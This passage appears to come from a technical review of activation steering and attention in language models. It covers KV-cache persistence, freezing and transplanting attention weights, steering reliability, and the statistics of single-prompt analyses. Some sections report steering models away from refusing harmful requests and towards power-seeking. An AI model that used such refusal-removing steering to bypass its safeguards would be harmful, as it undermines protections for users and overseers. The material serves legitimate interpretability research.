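Farahani and colleagues record the largest attention weight that any head gives to the false answer and to the subject of the question. The prompt is the same with and without steering and the answers are short, so differences in the text barely affect the comparison. However, if one head already gives a token a weight of 0.95, the maximum can hide large changes in all the other heads. The attention weights, together with measurements of the MLPs and of each layer's predictions, led the researchers to describe an asymmetry. Adding a vector at any of several positions could make the model copy, but restoring its own knowledge worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the text less fluent.

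Attention before steering can also help choose the steering vector. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, built a vector for each of 512 concepts, such as a fear of marriage, from prompts with and without an instruction to adopt the concept. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they used the activations at whichever template token attended most to the instruction. The resulting vectors steered the model successfully for 78.2 per cent of the concepts, compared with 61.3 per cent for vectors built from the best fixed token.

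### What steering leaves in the KV cache

After steering stops, the steered keys and values remain in the cache, and the words the model wrote under steering remain in the context. Separating these two influences requires a comparison that varies only the text and the cache, independently of each other, with the steering vector off during measurement.

Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran such a comparison on seven open models in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. Each model wrote short descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", over 12 turns. While the model processed one of the zones, they added a vector made from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. They then switched the vector off and asked which zone the model would continue in.

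The steered descriptions affected the choice even when the model reprocessed them without steering, so the words alone had an effect. The original cache, with its steered keys and values, had an additional effect. In a second experiment, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering, and the researchers added the vector only while rebuilding the cache. The words were the same in every condition, but the choice still moved in the direction of the vector.

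In one session with OLMo-2-32B, the model's preference for the steered zone rose from 1.78 nats with an unsteered cache to 3.53 with a steered one, which multiplies the odds of choosing that zone by almost six. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. The cache effect was clear in five of the seven models and about equally large on steered and unsteered text, so the effects of the cache and the text were nearly additive.

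The experiment recorded the models' choices but did not measure attention. Steered keys could redirect attention to the zone's description, and steered values could change what information the model takes from it. When Berg and Kaiser replaced only the keys or only the values, they found no consistent pattern across models. The size of the cache effect also depended on the model reading the cache. With the same text and vector, the effect was small in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and much larger after preference training.

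In a test on mathematical reasoning, the effect of steering persisted much less. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, where expressions of doubt about the answer often begin. He ran 789 steered answers, with 1.93 million tokens, through the model again with and without the vector. The vector made tokens directly after a steered break more probable by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which the vector could affect only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the factors were between 0.8 and 1.2.

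The two results are compatible because Vitenko steered about one token in a hundred, whereas Berg and Kaiser steered whole turns, and because the measurements differ in sensitivity. A weak influence can decide a choice between two meaningless names, since neither is right, but most words in a calculation follow from the words before them. In Vitenko's experiment, the vector changed the first word of a paragraph, and the rest followed mainly from that word. A before-and-after comparison of attention would count the whole change as an effect of steering, although almost none of it passes through the cached vectors.

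Brief steering can have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models on five tasks, starting at the last prompt token and stopping soon afterwards. Steering this short span, sometimes only that one token, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and did less harm to other abilities. It also influenced the format of final answers that came after a long passage of reasoning.

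Their theory compares the steered token with an added instruction. Suppose that, for one query, the last prompt token has an exponential of 2 and a value of 4, and an instruction token would have an exponential of 6 and a value of 8. Together they would add 2 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 56 to the numerator of the head's output and 8 to the denominator. A single token with an exponential of 8 and a value of 7 adds the same amounts. Steering can turn the last prompt token into such a token if some change to its internal state alters the key without altering the value.

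The match is exact for one head and one query, and becomes less accurate the more later queries differ from that one. In the example, steering makes the last prompt token's exponential four times as large, so its recorded attention weight rises. The increase comes from the missing instruction's content, which the token now also carries, and not from greater attention to the original word.

Some methods edit the key-value cache directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cached keys and values of one token after the model has processed the prompt, then lets generation proceed normally. The paper argues that the effects of repeated activation steering can grow across layers and decoding steps, and that a single edit avoids this. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) changes only cached values, arguing that adding vectors to cached keys is destructive under rotary position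 encoding.

Whether the effects of steering accumulate seems to depend on how often it is applied. In an earlier test with about 36 steered paragraph breaks per answer, Vitenko found no sign of damage. Through the fiftieth paragraph, steering removed at least 99 per cent of the paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt, and the text did not become more repetitive. He contrasts this with other work in which editing the state at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

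## Testing whether the change in attention causes the change in behaviour

A vector added to the residual stream changes attention weights, values and MLP inputs together, so a shift in attention can accompany a change in behaviour without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, researchers run the model on the same text with and without steering, then copy the attention weights from one run into the other. If the steered run loses the behaviour when given the unsteered run's weights (freezing), steering needed the change in attention to produce it. If the unsteered run shows the behaviour when given the steered run's weights (transplanting), the change in attention was enough by itself.

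### Exchanging the weights between two runs

Suppose steering changes the head that processes "humans cannot eat" in two ways. It moves the attention weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, and it adds (3, −1) to every value vector. We can then pair the weights from either the steered or the unsteered run with the values from either run, which gives four combinations.

| Combination | Weights | Values | Head output |
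|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Unsteered | Unsteered | (7.55, 3.35) |
| Steering | Steered | Steered | (8.78, 4.78) |
| Frozen weights | Unsteered | Steered | (10.55, 2.35) |
| Transplanted weights | Steered | Unsteered | (5.78, 5.78) |

Suppose later layers produce some behaviour whenever the second number is above 4. Steering triggers it by raising that number from 3.35 to 4.78. Transplanting the attention weights also triggers it, and freezing them prevents it, so this behaviour depends on attention. Suppose another behaviour appears whenever the first number is above 8. Steering triggers it too, but transplanting the weights does not, and freezing them does not prevent it, because the added values trigger it. The same vector in the same head can therefore cause one behaviour through attention and another through values, so the result of a freezing experiment applies only to the behaviour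 that the researchers scored.

Freezing the attention weights can also miss a real effect of attention. If the change in attention and some other change in the model were each enough to trigger the behaviour, the behaviour would persist after freezing, even though transplanting the changed weights could produce it alone. Running both experiments avoids this mistake.

### Refusal steering with frozen attention

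Cheng and colleagues froze attention in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B while steering the models towards refusing 100 harmless requests and away from refusing 100 harmful ones.

At each decoding step, they first ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights. They then ran it on the same tokens with steering, replaced the attention weights in every layer with the stored ones, and added the most probable next token from this second run to the input for both runs. The stored weights therefore came from an unsteered model processing text that the steered run had generated, such as an opening apology. Freezing the attention weights in this way removed the steering vector's direct effect on attention but kept the effect of the changed text.

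They also froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values in one and to the MLPs in the other. The table shows how many percentage points steering success fell for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order.

| What the researchers froze or removed | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 3, 11, 5 | 6, 15, 13 | 8.83 |
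| All values | 57, 96, 47 | 74, 60, 50 | 64.00 |
| Vector's direct contribution to values | 35, 86, 17 | 60, 38, 46 | 47.00 |
| Vector's direct contribution to MLPs | 29, 50, 60 | 23, 76, 33 | 45.17 |

Freezing the weights reduced steering's success rate far less than freezing the values did, in every model and on both kinds of request. The losses are differences between two success rates, in percentage points, although the paper calls them percentages. On harmful requests, steering succeeded 80 to 85 per cent of the time with nothing frozen, so freezing the weights removed 8 to 18 per cent of those successes. Each test used 100 requests, so the smallest losses represent only a few answers and could be due to chance.

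About three quarters of the effect that freezing the values removed comes from the vector's direct contribution to those values. The rest comes from changes that earlier heads and MLPs made to the residual stream. Each component's output also reaches the components after it, so the losses in the table overlap and cannot be added up.

Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a second method, using gradients to estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributes to steering. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect, and almost none of the strongest ones led into queries or keys. They repeated the analysis in Gemma and Llama with vectors from two other training methods and found that roughly 90 per cent or more of the important connections were the same. The small role of attention weights is therefore probably not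 specific to one way of making the vector, although the freezing test used only one.

It is harder to say whether this is specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues studied one behaviour and steered at one layer in each model, and they note that some findings may not extend to other concepts. Refusal may depend unusually little on attention, since much the same apology fits almost any request and the model can write it without retrieving details from the prompt. Cheng and colleagues also did not transplant attention weights from a steered run into an unsteered one, so the weights might still be able to produce some refusals on their own.

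### A reasoning vector that works after attention

Sinii and colleagues found that a vector can improve mathematical reasoning with little contribution from attention weights, even though such reasoning should depend more on details in the prompt. They kept the model's parameters fixed, trained the vectors by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

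In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector that works through one head's values is normally added just before the last layer. When Sinii and colleagues also tried adding it just after that layer's attention step, it kept over half of its gain. The corresponding vector in Llama 3.1 8B kept about 70 per cent. New vectors trained for the later point matched the originals, with average scores of 38.8 for Qwen and 19.9 for Llama.

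The moved vector lost part of its gain, so the original makes some use of the attention step. In Qwen, it probably uses what that one head copies. Sinii and colleagues never froze the weights of all heads at once, so a joint change in the weights of several heads might explain the missing 30 per cent in Llama. The newly trained vector shows that attention isn't necessary for a gain of this size, but it may work differently from the vector it replaced.

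The experiment also covers only the last layer. Cheng and colleagues criticise this because researchers more often steer in the middle of a model, where the vector passes through many more attention layers.

A change in behaviour can also cause the change in attention, as Sinii and colleagues' results for a vector added after the last layer illustrate. Such a vector cannot change attention weights at its own decoding step, because all the attention has already taken place. In Qwen, it still closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering the model, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. From the second decoding step on, the steered model attends to a text that starts differently, so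 its recorded attention changes as well.

### Transplanted patterns in a looped transformer

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) report an experiment in which attention weights accounted for nearly all of the effect of steering. They studied looped transformers, which pass their internal states through the same layers several times before choosing a token. One was Ouro-2.6B, a language model they ran with four loops.

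Each prompt contained ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", in shuffled order, and asked who has the letter after a given number of steps. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on questions with up to four steps, then froze its parameters. To steer the model, they trained a linear map on questions with up to eight steps and applied the map to every token's state before the second, third and fourth loops. The map multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so it is more flexible than a steering vector.

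They then exchanged the attention weights of 16 heads in the fourth loop, only while the model processed the prompt. The table gives the number of correct answers to 256 eight-step questions.

| Run | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 |
| Steered | 251 |
| Unsteered, with steered weights | 248 |
| Steered, with unsteered weights | 0 |
| Unsteered, with steered values | 0 |
| Unsteered, with steered weights in 16 other heads | 0 |
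| Unsteered, with weights from an unrelated prompt | 0 |

The change in the attention weights was necessary, and almost sufficient, for the change in behaviour. The last two rows also show that not just any disturbance of the weights, or any part of the steered pattern, would have helped.

Another experiment tested the effect of where the heads attend separately from the effect of the information they output. Suppose two prompts share the first seven steps from Alice, which bring the letter to Carol. Carol then passes it to David in the first prompt and to Emma in the second. The question in the first prompt starts from Alice, so its answer is David, while the question in the second starts from someone else and has a different answer. Replacing the heads' attention weights in the second run with those from the first should make the heads attend to Carol's sentence in the second prompt, so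 the model should answer "Emma". Replacing the heads' outputs instead should make it answer "David". Across 256 such pairs, replacing the weights produced the answer corresponding to "Emma" 182 times, and replacing the outputs produced the answer corresponding to "David" 240 times.

The effect was weaker in three small models that Wu and colleagues trained to follow arrows from point to point in a graph. Steering raised accuracy on the next step from 39.2 to 99.7 per cent. Transplanting the steered attention weights into the unsteered run raised it only to 61.6 per cent, which is 37 per cent of the gain, and freezing the attention weights lowered the steered model's accuracy to 68.1 per cent. Part of the difference may be because the test exchanged attention weights in only one of the two layers and only at the answer position. Wu and colleagues chose these three models because they sometimes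 predicted one step ahead and sometimes two, so the averages do not describe such models in general.

The contrast with refusal makes sense given the task, because the answer to a letter question is a name in one of ten similar sentences, and the model can find it only by reading the right one. Adding the same vector to every value would not identify that sentence. The kind of steering matters too, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary steering vectors would work the same way, even on this task. The linear map for Ouro has about 4.2 million parameters, compared with 2,048 for a vector of the same width, and it changes each token's state according to that state's content, so it can redirect attention more precisely than a fixed vector.

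### The right answer from an unusual internal state

Even when steering produces the right answer, the model may not arrive at it in its usual way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this with prompts that contain ten worked examples of a task. A Qwen model had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt had one version with correct answers and another with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might appear with "gato" and "cat" with "perro".

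The researchers built a steering vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. They added it to the last token's internal state in shuffled prompts, at a single layer. For comparison, they replaced that state with the one from the correct prompt, either at the same layer only or at that layer and every later one. Replacing the state at all of these layers produced the target answer on all 64 test prompts. The effect of each change is how much it raised the target answer's log-probability relative to that of an alternative. The table gives the other effects as percentages of the effect of replacing the state at all of these layers.

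| Change to the last prompt token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, one layer | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Steering vector, full strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |

The natural change is the difference between the token's states in the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The effective steering vectors had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen, 77 times the median natural change, and 20.22 in Llama, 26 times the median. Steering therefore worked without recreating the state the model reaches when the examples are correct.

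The one-layer replacement may have failed because the shuffled examples were still in the prompt, so later layers could go on attending to them and undo the change. Shih and colleagues accept that the information about the task may be spread over several tokens or layers. The size of the vector is a more serious problem. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, built from related activations, worked at least as well, with effects of 61 to 67 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a random one. In Llama, only the intended vector had a large effect. At least for Qwen, attention recorded under such steering would be weak evidence of how the model normally forms the past tense.

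Shih and colleagues found a case in which an edit changed a state that the model uses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a state, training it to write down the state after every move. One part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's internal state at the token where the model had just written it, but left the written token unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91 per cent in another. Random edits of the same kind had this effect in about 2 per cent of cases.

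One experiment tested how the edited bit reaches the next prediction by blocking individual attention connections, each from one token to another in one layer. In the first version of the puzzle, blocking a single connection in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the edit's effect, while blocking a similar connection from a different token removed almost none. In the second version, blocking the most important connection removed only 24 per cent of the effect, and blocking four together removed 68.7 per cent.

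These results are compatible with a small effect of freezing, because blocking a connection stops everything that passes through it, while freezing only fixes its weight. Suppose a head gives the edited token a weight of 0.6 both before and after the edit. Blocking the connection would cancel the edit, but freezing the weight would change nothing, since the head would still copy the new bit. Shih and colleagues' experiment shows that the edited information travels through attention, but not whether the edit also redirected attention.

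The blocking tests apply only to edits of this bit. When the researchers steered the first version of the puzzle with a vector built like those for verbs and translation, the model gave the target state in 64.3 per cent of new cases. Only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay along the directions that represent the bit, so the vector mostly changed something else, though the result was similar.

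### Steering and its side effects

The refusal result is mostly compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding that rerouted attention drives both the intended effect of query steering and the damage to other abilities, because the interventions act at different places in the model. A query vector acts only through attention weights, so freezing those weights at their unsteered values in every layer would remove both effects. A vector added to the residual stream can also act through values and MLPs, and refusal steering works mostly through these.

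Cheng and colleagues counted refusals but did not test whether their steered models could still solve arithmetic problems. Luo and colleagues tested both the target behaviour and unrelated skills. Their comparison of steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B includes some that do not act on queries. Power-seeking is scored from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages.

| Where the vector enters | Power-seeking | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
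|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Queries | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Head outputs | 2.59 | 66.8 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
| Residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |

A vector added to a head's output cannot change that head's own attention weights at the same step, because the head has already used them. Such a vector still did about as much damage as a query vector with a similar steering effect. The scores are consistent with two explanations. The vector may change attention indirectly, by altering the residual stream from which later layers compute their queries and keys. It may also do harm without changing attention, for example by obscuring information that the model needs.

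The damage could also be a general effect of pushing a model strongly towards some behaviour. Light fine-tuning towards the same behaviours, which adds no vector, lowered the GSM8K score to 29.0. But the damage is avoidable, at least for query steering. Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with ordinary vectors shortened to the same length in the heads that SKOP corrects. Truthfulness was almost equal, at 64.1 and 64.5, while the average score on HellaSwag and GSM8K was 62.6 with SKOP and 36.4 without it. The direction of a query vector, and with it the kind of rerouting, therefore matters more for the side effects than for the target behaviour.

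For residual-stream steering, the closest evidence on retrieval comes from Farahani and colleagues, who steered Gemma away from a false answer in the prompt. Attention to the false answer rose at the steered layer and fell in later ones, attention to the subject of the question increased, and the model switched to the answer it had learned in training. They describe the vector as a jamming signal that disrupts attention. This is plausible, because copying an answer from the prompt requires an attention head to attend to it. But the vector also changed the values at the false answer's tokens, and without freezing the attention weights, we can't tell which change made the model stop copying.

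No study appears to have frozen attention during residual-stream steering and then measured performance on unrelated reasoning or retrieval tasks. Luo and colleagues leave residual-stream steering to future work. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, ran a similar test, but froze the heads' outputs, which combine attention weights and values, and measured whether a model trained to detect steering reported it.

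The missing experiment could apply Cheng and colleagues' procedure to a power-seeking vector on GSM8K problems. If freezing the attention weights as they were without steering brought accuracy back from about 14 towards 75 per cent, and the answers still showed power-seeking, then the change in attention would cause the loss of accuracy but not the power-seeking. Freezing would then also be a remedy, although it requires two forward passes for every token. If accuracy stayed low, most of the damage would probably come from the value vectors and MLPs. However, freezing might itself cause errors, because it combines steered value vectors with unsteered attention weights, which never happens in normal use. Freezing the weights in one layer at a time would help to show whether it does.

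## What can be concluded from one prompt

Suppose a steered model gets one arithmetic problem wrong, then gets it right when a researcher freezes its attention weights. If nothing else differed between the two runs, the mistake depended on the change in attention. The researcher still doesn't know whether freezing would correct one wrong answer in twenty or nearly all of them.

One prompt can show that an effect is possible or that a universal claim is false, but not how common the effect is or how large it usually is. For example, if a truthfulness vector makes the false answer to one question more probable, then the claim that the vector always helps is false. Even this conclusion requires a controlled comparison, because random sampling alone can change an answer.

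### How common and how large

If an effect occurs in a fraction $p$ of all prompts, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn prompts all show it is $p^n$. If all $n$ do, the 95 per cent lower bound on $p$ is $0.05^{1/n}$, the value at which this chance is 5 per cent.

| Prompts drawn, all showing the effect | Lower bound on the frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

By the same arithmetic, an effect that appears in none of 10 random prompts could still occur in up to 26 per cent of prompts.

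Estimating the size of an effect and its uncertainty requires at least two prompts, because the uncertainty depends on how much the effect varies between prompts. If the measured effects are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of $s$, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about $9s$ on either side of their average with two prompts, $0.7s$ with ten and $0.2s$ with a hundred.

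All these figures assume random prompts. A researcher who looks through 100 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one example of an effect that occurs in only 2 per cent of prompts. If only that example is published, readers cannot even conclude that the effect occurs in more than 5 per cent of prompts. Shih and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They chose tasks, layers and strengths that gave a strong steering effect, so their experiment shows how steering works when it succeeds but does not measure how often it succeeds.

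### Many decoding steps, few prompts

A 500-token answer provides 500 rows of attention weights per head, but these are not 500 independent samples. All the steps share one question and one system message, and each step attends to text from the steps before it. If any two steps of the same answer have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts with $m$ steps each are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

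independent observations. The table shows four ways to collect 1,000 steps when the correlation is 0.3.

| Prompts | Steps per prompt | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

At a correlation of 0.3, one prompt provides the equivalent of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent observations, however long the answer. Extra steps describe that answer more accurately, but the correlation cannot be estimated from one answer because it depends on how much answers to different prompts vary. Luo and colleagues' figures for lost focus mass are percentages of all combinations of head and decoding step. Their precision therefore depends much more on the number of prompts than on the number of combinations.

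### Searching through many heads

In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 will pass a test at the 5 per cent level even if steering affects none of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, to give a threshold of about 0.00005 per head. If the test only counts whether attention rose or fell on each prompt, a head chosen in advance passes the ordinary threshold when attention moves in the same direction on all of 6 prompts, while a head picked from the 1,024 needs the same result on all of 16 prompts to pass the corrected one.

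The same problem arises when a researcher tries several layers, steering strengths or ways of summarising attention and reports the best one. Dangal and Shakya applied the Bonferroni correction to about 63 tests of how much function words matter at different distances. When they repeated the experiment with identical settings, the estimated effects varied by up to a factor of two between runs.

A larger sample and a strict threshold do not remove an error that affects every prompt. In the same paper, attention in Llama 3.2 1B appeared to be 3.7 times as high at a distance of 100 tokens as at 5 tokens. This peak was false because the sampling scheme had made some of the 100-token distances end at the first token, which is the attention sink, and sampling more texts the same way would have made the peak look more certain.

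### An early warning from BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how convincing a pattern from one source of text can be. They found the ten sentences in a dataset that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, a language model from 2018. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, to historical events or dates when they came from Wikipedia, and to characters taking something out of a pocket or bag when they came from novels.

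Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had selected them. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and in 14 per cent of the randomly drawn sets. But both also saw one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar internal states, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

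The experiment studied neurons, but a head that appears to attend specifically to instructions in one prompt could be misleading in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that several kinds of analysis, including causal ones, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. It argues for testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating the uncertainty.

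### Steering varies between inputs

Early work on steering vectors mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they varied the steering strength and fitted a line to the difference in logits between the intended answer and the other one. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

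Some of this variation came from the answer labels. The researchers made A and B the intended answer equally often in the training examples, but many vectors still worked better with one letter than the other, and the better letter differed between datasets. A vector could therefore look strong on one prompt and weak on the same question with the options swapped.

Adding instructions to the system or user message weakened steering on average, but the datasets that had been easiest to steer mostly stayed the easiest. The rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The two models also largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer, with a correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that the success of steering depends more on the behaviour than on the model.

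*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering Llama 2 7B Chat had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across 36 datasets. At the average rate, a study of one random prompt has a one-in-three chance of finding the opposite of the usual effect. With three random prompts, steering would work as intended on all of them only 30 per cent of the time.

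They also built seven versions of each vector, each from a different kind of prompt, for example with or without worked examples. The versions steered about equally well on average, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A shift in attention under one version may therefore be absent under another that changes the behaviour just as much.

The number of examples also affects how consistent a steering vector is. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied so widely that Braun and colleagues could not compare the kinds of prompt, whereas vectors computed repeatedly from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the two examples in each pair pointed in similar directions, which a researcher can check before steering.

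Both studies measured small changes in the logits of answer tokens. A shift in the wrong direction does not always change the model's answer, and the proportions may differ in free-form text.

### Steering varies between models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of replacing worked examples in a prompt with a vector. The first uses a function vector, built from attention-head outputs as in Shih and colleagues' work. The second uses a task vector, which is the model's internal state at one layer, taken from a prompt that contains examples. The tests used 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, on up to 36 models from 14 families. The table shows how often a vector recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reached with five worked examples.

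| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The second row is optimistic because it reports the best score from many combinations of settings for each model and task. Even so, function vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

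A third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family DoLa's developers had tested, from 26 to 32 per cent. Of nine other models, only Pythia 6.9B improved, and three got worse. Da Silva and colleagues could not explain these differences by the models' architecture or training.

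### Circuits and head roles across prompts

Researchers often explain how a model performs a task by identifying a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the behaviour. A popular test case is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) calculated the exact effect of every connection in the smallest GPT-2 model for individual prompts of this kind. A connection's effect varied strongly from prompt to prompt, so one prompt gives a poor estimate of its usual importance.

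Much of the variation between circuits corresponds to differences in the prompts' wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 had to choose a singular or plural verb. Sentences from the same template mostly had similar circuits, but the templates formed two groups with almost no overlap. Even if ten prompts from one template gave the same circuit, we could therefore infer little about the next template. In one case, applying a circuit from one sentence to another to encourage plural verbs made the model more likely to choose a singular one.

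Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain one such difference by tracing what makes each head attend where it does. In GPT-2, the circuits for the sentence about Mary and John depended on which name came first, and in Pythia 160M they depended on the surrounding words. One GPT-2 head in layer 9 copies the correct name in both orders. If that name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the layer 9 head attends to it because of this mark. If the name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The head can thus attend to the correct name for different reasons, and removing the mark would probably affect its attention only when that name comes second. A language model generated these descriptions of the cues, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

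Circuits that look different may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five Pythia models, changing only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also returned different circuits, so the search seems to pick one of several equivalent sets of connections.

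This result weakens any argument based only on how much two circuits overlap. A more direct test is whether a circuit from one kind of prompt works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports this test on 136 pairs of task variants in three models. The circuits worked in both directions in fewer than half of the pairs. Overlap only weakly predicted success, with a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. Makou and colleagues probably got a different result because they replaced the tokens but kept the task and its structure fixed.

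Claims about the role of a single head can be tested in a similar way. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that seemed to determine which calculation Qwen2.5-7B performed on clock times. Removing five heads damaged the answers, and restoring the normal output of one of them over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. If that head represented "add", copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. Copying it raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but copying from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.34. The head was therefore carrying general information about its prompt. None of the heads tested this way in three models transferred an operation cleanly.

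### Where one prompt is useful

Some heads behave the same way on nearly every prompt. *APP* (2025) describes heads that attend to the previous token whatever the text is. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds heads whose average behaviour follows from general statistics of which tokens occur together, while induction heads depend on the particular context. One prompt can illustrate a previous-token head, but it takes many prompts to show that a head attends to the previous token regardless of the text.

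Some broader patterns also hold across models. Dangal and Shakya found that average attention fell steeply over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off in every model, though at different rates. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same three head roles in four models under two orderings of the prompt. The number of heads in each role was less stable. In Qwen3-8B, one role had 66 heads under the first ordering and 116 under the second. Model size may also matter, since *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that the heads it studied were more robust to changes in word position and part of speech in a 410-million-parameter model than in one with 14 million.

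Single prompts are a good source of hypotheses. When the steered model claimed not to know the price of a pizza, its answer suggested a type of error that Luo and colleagues could then count across many answers. Studying prompts individually can also reveal differences that an average hides. A circuit averaged over prompts with "Mary" and "John" in both orders would mix two ways of finding the name and might not describe either one.

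Sometimes the question is about one prompt, for instance when an operator wants to know why a model ignored a particular instruction. How often this happens on other prompts is irrelevant to that question, but other prompts can still help answer it. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a search for a circuit can fail on a question and succeed on paraphrases of it, and that the circuits from the paraphrases can reproduce the model's answer to the original.

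### A worked study design

Suppose a researcher adds a vector for brevity while a model answers the question about eating helicopters, and attention to the system message falls by 0.08 in several heads. To find out whether this drop is typical, the researcher draws 400 other questions at random from a log of real conversations. The researcher leaves out the original question because the hypothesis came from it.

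| Questions | Use |
|---|---|
| 250 | Building the brevity vector |
| 50 | Choosing the layer, the strength and five heads |
| 100 | Testing, with every choice already fixed |

The single outcome is the average drop in the system message's share of non-sink attention in the five heads over the first 40 generated tokens. Choosing it in advance leaves only one comparison to test. Both runs use the same unsteered text under teacher forcing, and the researcher can later add the effect of the changed text with a crossed comparison. To study particular parts of the answer, such as the opening joke, the researcher would tag tokens by role instead of counting positions.

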